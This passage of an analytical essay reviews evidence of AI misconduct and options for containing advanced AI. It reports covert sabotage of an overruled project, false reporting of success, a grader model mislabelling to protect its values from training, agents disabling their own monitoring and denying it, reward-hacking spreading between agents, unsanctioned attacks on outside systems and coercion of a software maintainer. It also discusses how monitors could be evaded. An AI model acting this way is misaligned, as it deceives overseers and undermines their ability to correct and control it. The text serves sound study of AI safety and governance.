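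In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project that would damage a model's ability to describe its own inner states. The files it read showed that it had objected and the project leader had overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, and in eight more it interfered but told the team. After secretly interfering in one run, it reported success and admitted the truth only when the leader questioned it directly. The other 11 models interfered secretly in one of 220 runs, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

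Gemini acted covertly and against clear instructions. But the researchers had supplied the motive by having it read earlier objections that they had scripted in its name. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

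In a second simulation, a company founder asked the model to alter records in ways that hid a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The models that tampered did harm by obeying the founder, so none of the five explanations is needed. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 warned the investors without the founder's knowledge, though he had told it to stop.

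The strongest evidence of a motive comes from a simpler experiment in the same study. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. Each judge only had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no. The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how the judge's developer, Anthropic or another company, would use the label in training.

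| What the judge read about the label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The truthful label would discourage such refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The false label would discourage such refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |

When no sentence described the consequences, Mythos Preview gave wrong labels 27.8% of the time. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control. The models' answers changed when only the stated consequence changed. In some of its written reasoning, Claude made the motive explicit, weighing the truthful label against the behaviour that label would train away.

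The effect shrank when the researchers defined obedience more strictly. Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 6.7% of cases and mostly refused to give a label, which Anthropic's rules allow. Several Claude models still sometimes gave a false label even with an explicit option to decline, from 4.4% of the time for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. In the original version, models from other companies were much less affected, giving wrong labels in about 1% to 14% of cases. But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models hold strongly, and other models might react the same way to something they had learned to care about.

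This resembles one of Bostrom's convergent aims, preserving one's current goals, except that Claude seemed to be protecting good conduct in future models more than its own existence. Hostility doesn't explain this behavior. The danger is that developers who use AI to grade other AI could get false results from a well-intentioned grader.

A model's reasoning about its training can be hard to interpret, and what it writes doesn't always reflect what caused its behaviour. OpenAI has had this problem with what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about what a test or training exercise will reward. Late in one training run, this reasoning was so elaborate that in some scenarios OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. A model could also correctly recognise a safety test but misbehave because it wrongly guesses that the test rewards misbehaviour.

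### Incidents nobody had planned

Experiments designed to provoke misconduct can't establish how often AI systems misbehave otherwise. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, excludes such experiments. It still includes 24 incidents from public documents and more than 100 task solutions that METR judged to be cheating. METR believes most of the 24 incidents happened in real use.

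OpenAI now publishes some of the cases of its agents misbehaving. Four that it disclosed in October 2026 involved financial, medical and government data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI took months to discover two of them, which it classed as critical.

In September, OpenAI published six cases from the training and evaluation of unreleased models. They included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This does not necessarily show rebellion, because dropping a restriction would also help an agent that was only trying to complete its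 task.

The published cases do not include every incident. OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the edits because the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

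In October OpenAI described agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of them later denied doing so. Persistence at a task could explain why an agent would weaken a monitor that was in the way, but it explains the later denial less well. A habit of gaming rewards might explain the denial better, because an agent can score well in training by reporting success and leaving out what went wrong.

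There is some evidence that such habits spread to other behaviour. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to game its rewards on real coding tasks. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

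Anthropic's Claude models attacked outside systems, including a real company's website, during evaluations before release. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own secured test environment to reach outside resources, although models did use errors in how staff had set up the environment.

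These attacks are poor evidence of a wish to harm anyone, because Claude had good reason to think its targets weren't real. But they also show why role-play is not a fully reassuring explanation, since a model that would behave better in the real world still has to recognize when it is there.

In ordinary use, rates of misconduct seem to be very low. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's automated monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than two in a million. It found no overtly malicious actions. A billion responses could still include up to 100,000 circumventions and 2,000 clearly dishonest responses, and these figures cover only the misconduct that the monitoring detected.

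The incident that looks most like spite involved an agent running on someone's personal setup. Lynch and colleagues recount that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Such pressure is still a means to an end. The agent could also have picked up its manner from the many quarrels between programmers in its training data.

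### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these findings concern single agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied groups of agents in 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written only to pass the test, and Vaid counted any such code as cheating. Of the agents that worked alone, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

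A third of the agents in new teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

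An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents took the record as permission to cheat and that they learned from it a method that worked. Both are probably right. Agents copied accepted cheats much more often than identical ones with another label or none, which suggests that permission mattered. But most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, which they would have had little reason to do if only permission mattered.

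The habit of cheating did not always persist or spread. When agents worked on a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none cheated on the next problem. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

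Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid is cautious about this result because Hu and colleagues found in another setting that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Reward gaming, helped by imitation, fits these results well. The results also make tests of single agents less reassuring. If superintelligence takes the form of many cooperating copies, as Ngo expects, developers could approve a model that behaves well alone but badly in a group. However, Vaid's agents were only trying to get code accepted, and every task had the same kind of fault. It is unknown whether more serious misconduct would spread in the same way.

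### Which explanations fit

| Behaviour | Explanation that fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in the 2025 test | Role-play | Training on stories about good AIs sharply reduced it |
| Resistance to shutdown | Persistence at a task | It vanished when shutdown came after the task or clearly took priority |
| Gemini's secret sabotage | Unclear, perhaps role-play | The script included objections in Gemini's own name |
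| Claude's false labels | Protecting values, a relative of self-preservation | The labels changed with their stated effect on training |
| Metagaming in OpenAI's models | Reward gaming | The models reasoned about what a test or training exercise would reward |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | Persistence, perhaps with reward gaming | It happened during ordinary tasks, but one agent denied it |
| Claude's attacks on outside systems | Role-play based on a false belief | The evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation |
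| The attack on matplotlib's maintainer | Persistence, perhaps with imitation of people | The agent was trying to get its rejected code accepted |
| Cheating in groups | Reward gaming, spread by imitation | Accepted cheats were the most contagious |

All of these cases can be explained without hostility, and in none of them did a model clearly harm someone for no further purpose. This supports both the writers who expect danger from indifference more than from hatred and Pinker's complaint about "alpha-male psychology".

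The evidence that models try to preserve themselves as a means to other goals is mixed. Models reason that staying switched on, or keeping certain values, would serve some purpose, but so far this reasoning mostly concerns a particular task or label. These findings do not show a model pursuing survival or power across unrelated tasks.

### What this implies for more capable systems

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. He expects little dispute about the first two, which are that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future systems will too unless developers intervene. The third is that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he thinks the evidence for this is thin. The models in Palisade's experiment could do no significant harm, the experiment used a single task, and once the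 researchers told the models to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

He is right that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems might still stop if people's lives were at stake. But nobody can test the third claim directly until some AI can cause a catastrophe, so for now all the evidence has to come from milder cases.

Good behaviour by today's models is also weak evidence about their successors, since an AI seeking power might cooperate until it was more likely to succeed. Experiments in which models have very little to gain can't detect such an AI. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

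Greater capability has not had a consistent effect on misconduct so far. The three most capable models in Palisade's experiment resisted shutdown the most, yet Claude Opus 5.5, far more capable than any of them, was the only model in Vaid's experiments that never cheated. So misconduct doesn't automatically follow from intelligence, and training can greatly reduce it. But developers can also train a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 shows.

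Some of the causes may fade as models improve. A model that understands instructions better should be less confused about whether to finish its work or shut down, and better training could replace the behavior that models have learned from fictional villains. Persistence is less likely to fade, because customers pay for agents that keep working past obstacles. An agent that weakens a monitor to finish a coding job is not trying to rule anyone, but a much more capable agent with the same habit could remove far more important obstacles, including people's ability to stop it.

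AI models' efforts to protect their values could also become more dangerous. Claude gave false labels to defend a refusal to help with mass surveillance, and many people would applaud that refusal. A model with worse values could defend them in the same way, and a more capable model might not show the motive in its written reasoning.

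## Containment by confining AI or by not building it

Containment means preventing AI from overpowering humans, either by restricting what it can reach or by not building it. This is possible because people can still decide whether to build their potential rivals and how to confine them, a choice the ancestors of gorillas never had. Containment targets premise 3 of the second species argument, that AI will control humanity's future, so it could work even if nobody learned how to give an AI good goals.

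### Limiting what an AI can reach

Confinement keeps an AI away from networks, money, equipment and sometimes people. Developers can use it without knowing the AI's motives. For example, a developer can keep a model off the internet while investigating whether it resisted shutdown out of persistence or because it was playing a role.

Confinement should also make a takeover less attractive to an AI, because good barriers would lower its chance of success. But whoever confines an AI strictly may also be quicker to switch it off. An AI that expected this would attempt a takeover at worse odds, so the barriers would have to be much better to deter it.

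Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later led AI work at Microsoft, argues that containment must come before alignment. He says nobody can steer a system they can't control, so aligning an uncontained AI amounts to making a polite request. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he uses "containment" broadly to include both technical barriers and the laws and institutions that let a society restrict a technology or shut it down.

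His order makes sense for testing, because developers need to discover an AI's bad goals while the AI can do little damage. But an AI that wanted to get out would have a strong reason to behave well in confinement. So the plan works only if developers can eventually tell that the AI is safe to release, or if they never release it.

In a 2015 talk, Bostrom objected that an intelligent adversary anticipates the off switch. He also warned against assuming that people could keep a superintelligence locked up for ever. An AI has to communicate with someone to be of any use, which gives it a chance to influence them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists manipulation among the routes by which experts expect people to lose control. It also lists reliance, where people build an AI so deeply into their infrastructure that they no longer dare to turn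 it off.

Engineers usually guard against failure by adding barriers. If an AI faces four safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But if in one attempt out of 100 the AI works out what all four detect and evades them, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100, however well each safeguard works against accidents. Bostrom's objection is strongest here, because an adversary that plans will look for a weakness that the safeguards share.

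### What the undecidability proof rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appears to prove mathematically that confinement must fail. Its argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

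The newer proof transfers this result from halting to harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could examine any program with its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any calculation T with any input I. Write a new program that first carries out T on I, which by itself affects nobody, and does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. The new program causes harm if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
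4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. Because T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem.
5. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To determine whether the combined program is dangerous, Harm would have to settle the conjecture. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence because such a system could in principle run any program. By similar reasoning, they conclude that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

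The proof is sound, but the title claims more than the proof establishes. It shows that no single procedure can correctly judge every program, but containment doesn't require one. Anyone can verify that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. A cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs, perhaps including the Goldbach one, but it would never let a harmful one through.

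Confining a program does not always require predicting what it will do. Its operators can prevent many kinds of harm by running it on a computer with no connection to anything outside a sealed room. They can also cut the power after an hour, whether or not the program would ever have stopped on its own.

Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, so the theorem does not apply to them. This is correct but of little practical use. A machine with limited memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle an observer could find out which. But even 300 bits of memory have more than 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

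The proof does show that no checker can give a correct verdict on every AI. The more pressing problem is that developers can't prove much about their current models, which consist of enormous numbers of learned weights. A checker that blocked everything it couldn't verify would block all of today's leading models, so developers who want to use them have to rely on barriers and monitoring, which can fail.

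### OpenAI's pause and what followed

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, describes the events based on OpenAI's own account. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then took two and a half hours to stop the work. During the pause, it added two independent layers of blocking.

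*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as AI developed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted without internet access.

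In November, OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach combines four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. The balance between them changes as a model moves from research to public use.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
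|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

The first stage follows Suleyman's order. OpenAI puts isolation first because it accepts that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research. It also has its strongest models continually test the barriers. OpenAI argues that research models need stricter treatment, partly because they haven't finished their safety training and partly because the experiments can be very large. In one experiment, it had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

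The second stage removes most of the isolation. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. Much depends on that review, but a good score on a safety test can be misleading, as Sonnet 4.5 showed.

A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs. The models also stop if the central system breaks down. The 35 seconds aren't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, because they exclude the time people take to decide to give the order. OpenAI has partly addressed that delay by making the halt automatic when monitoring detects a model on the internet, but someone would still need to recognise subtler misconduct.

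The September agent was apparently trying to complete a search task and did little to hide its actions. The incident is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can catch a careless agent, but weak evidence that it could catch the adversary Bostrom describes. OpenAI checks how easy its models are to monitor, and regards a model as easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, but a model that understood this could stop writing down such intentions.

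Most of the institutions behind these rules are OpenAI's own. An internal safety group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. It described full safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. A company that both writes and judges its own safety case has a strong incentive to accept it, because it loses money while it waits.

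Confinement could protect people as long as the monitors understand what they are watching and the developer is willing to give up most of what the AI could earn outside. The developer's willingness may fail first, because commercial AI has to leave isolation to be worth its cost. OpenAI, for example, depends largely on its models' alignment once they reach customers. One company's barriers also don't confine another company's AI.

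### Agreements not to build superintelligence

The main advantage of banning advanced AI over confining it is that the people enforcing a ban only have to outwit other people, not an AI that could anticipate their measures. However, they also have to persuade those people to give up something valuable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. MIRI also doubts that AI would stay near the human level long enough for people to adapt. In the board game Go, programs had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and within about a year they never lost one against the best. The example shows that the range of human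 ability can be narrow, though AI may take longer to cross it in science and politics, which lack Go's fixed rules and clear winners.

Scher and colleagues (2025), all working with MIRI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and dangerous AI research but let people keep using existing AI. The draft limits training to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than some leading models had used by 2023. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

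The two limits work together. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would then need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so cheating with a single hidden cluster of that size would be slow. A cluster with a thousand times as many chips would be much easier to find. Few companies can make such chips, which helps inspectors track the supply.

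Better algorithms would weaken the cap every year. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is harder to enforce than the cap, because research needs only people, ideas and small experiments. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they concede that technical advances could undermine it and that the political will is missing.

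The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a narrower ban in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. He wants governments to ban systems that have all three properties and encourage powerful AI tools that lack at least one. His proposal would allow a highly intelligent program for designing proteins, or a general assistant that needs constant human supervision.

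Aguirre believes tools can provide most of the benefits that people hope to get from AGI, so his proposal involves a smaller sacrifice than MIRI's. It would also keep humans the dominant species, since tools don't compete with their users for control. But autonomy is a matter of degree. A company can turn a general assistant into an agent by giving it more tools and checking on it less often, and customers will pay for that. One engineer supervised Claude's work on the Bun program, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as constant supervision.

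### The calls for limits in 2026

Heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for limits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He didn't want to stop altogether. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that if careful developers stop, authoritarian governments will end up with the technology.

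OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two want laboratories to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase.

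Limiting AI's abilities relative to people's requires measuring the gap between them, but AI's abilities are so uneven that no single number can describe it. Stopping in time may also be difficult. If AI crosses the human range quickly, as in the Go example, a developer may discover that a model is over the limit only after training it.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) and Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) describe calls that governments and international bodies have also made. Most of the commitments are modest. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) gives the terms Anthropic has set for itself.

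| Call | What it would bind people to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | A general "speed limit"; for Anthropic, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks; other companies are free to carry on |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A ceiling on superintelligence relative to people, with safeguards before each rise | A proposal that needs rival laboratories to agree |
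| Paris Call, 9 November | Shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate" | Six countries and ten companies signed; the United States, China, Google and Meta did not |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | A request to governments, with no binding force |

None of these measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk and no deadline. Anthropic's delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but a wait of 14 days or six weeks helps only if the developer learns something in that time that would change its plans.

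OpenAI had already asked for binding rules in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supported mandatory national requirements and shared standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. He wanted them to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and he warned against turning them into restrictions on openly published models. That would spare small companies, but he also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. If they do, rules limited to a few laboratories would cover less of the danger each year.

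Altman told staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary joint pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that companies would need help from governments to act collectively, since governments could change the incentives and monitor compliance.

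The American government has so far refused to slow AI development. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. He said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead. In 2023 Russell, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI experiments, but the halt never happened.

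Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that help to explain such refusals. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, so a country that stops lets its rival win. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without upsetting the world order, so a ban would sacrifice large benefits to avoid an imaginary danger. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. Only this last doctrine gives every government a selfish reason to want nobody to have it.

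So the prospects for a ban depend a good deal on whether leaders believe AI can be aligned. Leaders who expect to control the AI have a reason to race to build it first. If they don't expect to control it, they have nothing to gain by winning, though each would still need to be convinced that the others understood this. Further incidents like those of 2026 could make leaders doubt that they can control AI, while well-behaved models could make them more confident and so more willing to race.

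Some arms control agreements have lasted a long time, and a treaty against building superintelligence could too if it had few holdouts and good inspections. But it would have to last until somebody learned to build superintelligence safely, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Deterrence between states

Without an agreement, a country might use force to stop a rival's AI development. Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat could keep the peace. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

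They argue that if a state built superintelligence and kept control of it, other states would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, those states would still be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. They conclude that this threat would deter any state from making a bid for dominance.

The threats would escalate in steps, from spying on a project to covert sabotage of its training runs, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that a state would back down early because it could foresee the later steps. To make this safer, they want governments to make the steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

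MAIM is the only one of the three kinds of containment that doesn't need trust. But each state must know roughly how far its rival has got, be able to stop that rival, and believe that going too far will bring an attack and holding back will prevent one.

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts most of this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. The doctrine might also encourage a state to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could prevent the attack.

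He also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. During the Cold War each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. With two RAND colleagues, Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watched each other with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics later in 2025, argued that states need not agree on exactly when an AI becomes superintelligent, because they could draw the line earlier, at AI research that runs without people. They also rejected the idea that promises could replace threats. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote their view that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

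An earlier line helps because it leaves more time to react. But AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and a spy would have trouble telling a project with a few human supervisors from one with none. Mazarr's point about destroying hundreds of sites applies less to sabotage, which might need to reach only a few systems. But sabotage that merely delays a project has to be repeated, and the victim learns from each attempt how to defend itself.

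Even a small chance of error would limit how long MAIM could last. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that one side misreads the other and attacks. The chance of at least one such attack over 20 years is then about 46%. Nuclear deterrence has lasted longer than that, but it didn't depend on attacking rivals to stop their research.

Mazarr would replace the threat with mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also proposes better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes protecting infrastructure and dispersing or hiding AI facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, none of which would give one country lasting dominance. If he is wrong and progress suddenly accelerates, the slower country would regret its pledge. Dispersing or hiding facilities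 would also make them harder to inspect, so a treaty like MIRI's would be harder to verify.

### A promise of restraint from the leading state

Patell and Guest consider the harder case in which the United States gets far ahead in AI. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries. Reassuring them would be in America's interest even if it expected to win a war, because a preventive attack by a nuclear power could be catastrophic.

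The obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Patell and Guest divide the problem into two parts. AI could make the United States so powerful that consequences that deter it today, such as damage to its reputation, would seem trivial. Its intentions could also change, because governments change and people with overwhelming power may come to want different things. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it was strong enough.

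One remedy is to make a promise more damaging to break, for example by making it publicly. They doubt that this would be enough, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no chance to respond. A stronger remedy, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling difficult or impossible, so that rivals wouldn't need to trust American intentions. They consider some of the possible mechanisms highly speculative.

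Their best point is that a promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival values its survival at 100 and expects to lose 8 in a preventive war, which would certainly remove the threat. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country dominance, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample others. Waiting has an expected loss of 10, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduce the 40% to 20%, the expected loss falls to 5 and the rival waits. But if the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain dominance, the promises would have to reduce the chance of trampling to below 8%.

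Restraint becomes harder as superintelligence gets closer. Patell and Guest point out that a promise of restraint might need to last only until rivals caught up or found other sources of strength. Such a temporary promise would work better in a slow, even race than in one where a small lead quickly grows into a large one.

A promise by the United States to Beijing would restrain the United States, but not the AI that gave the country its lead, if that AI were misaligned. Rivals who believed the promise would also have one less reason to interfere with the project. MAIM, by contrast, could delay a dangerous AI but might start a war in the process.

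## Détente by bargaining, deals and legal rights

People could also negotiate with the AI itself. Détente would be a stable peace between parties whose goals still conflict, kept because each side prefers it to fighting. Rival countries manage this most of the time. War kills people and destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than war would.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to ask why wars happen. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI that has goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what its opponents will do, and has roughly human-level power. Such AI would not need its own government to fight a war. A swarm of copies or a very large company run by AIs might be enough, and Goldstein thinks the war could also be a civil war inside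 an existing country.

### What each side would accept

Suppose that AI and humans both want a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the war destroys a fraction d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. The AI can then expect p(1 − d) from a war and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These are their disagreement points, meaning what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. Both sides prefer a settlement to a war if it gives the AI a share between

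p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

This is the bargaining range. Its width is d, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the AI will accept any share above 0.4 and humans will concede any share below 0.6. Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share humans expect from a war, not the most they would concede. In this example, that is also 0.4, so the range would shrink to a single point. With the limit corrected, his conclusion holds. Some division is better for both sides than fighting, as long as war destroys something and they agree about p.

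| AI's chance of victory | Fraction that war destroys | AI's share in a settlement | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% to 28% | 72% to 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 85.5% to 90.5% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Peace can also last without a new deal if the AI's present share is already inside the range. An AI that owns nothing and expects its developer to delete it has a share of about zero, so in this model it would fight for even a small chance of victory. People would have to give it something to keep the peace, and the amount would grow with its power.

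Goldstein says such models do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power grows. The last row of the table is close to that case. A settlement is still possible in theory, but the humans get almost nothing from it, and the AI would lose almost nothing by ignoring them. Gorillas are in that position, since they can't withhold anything people need or do much harm to people who take their forest.

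### Why a better deal might not prevent a war

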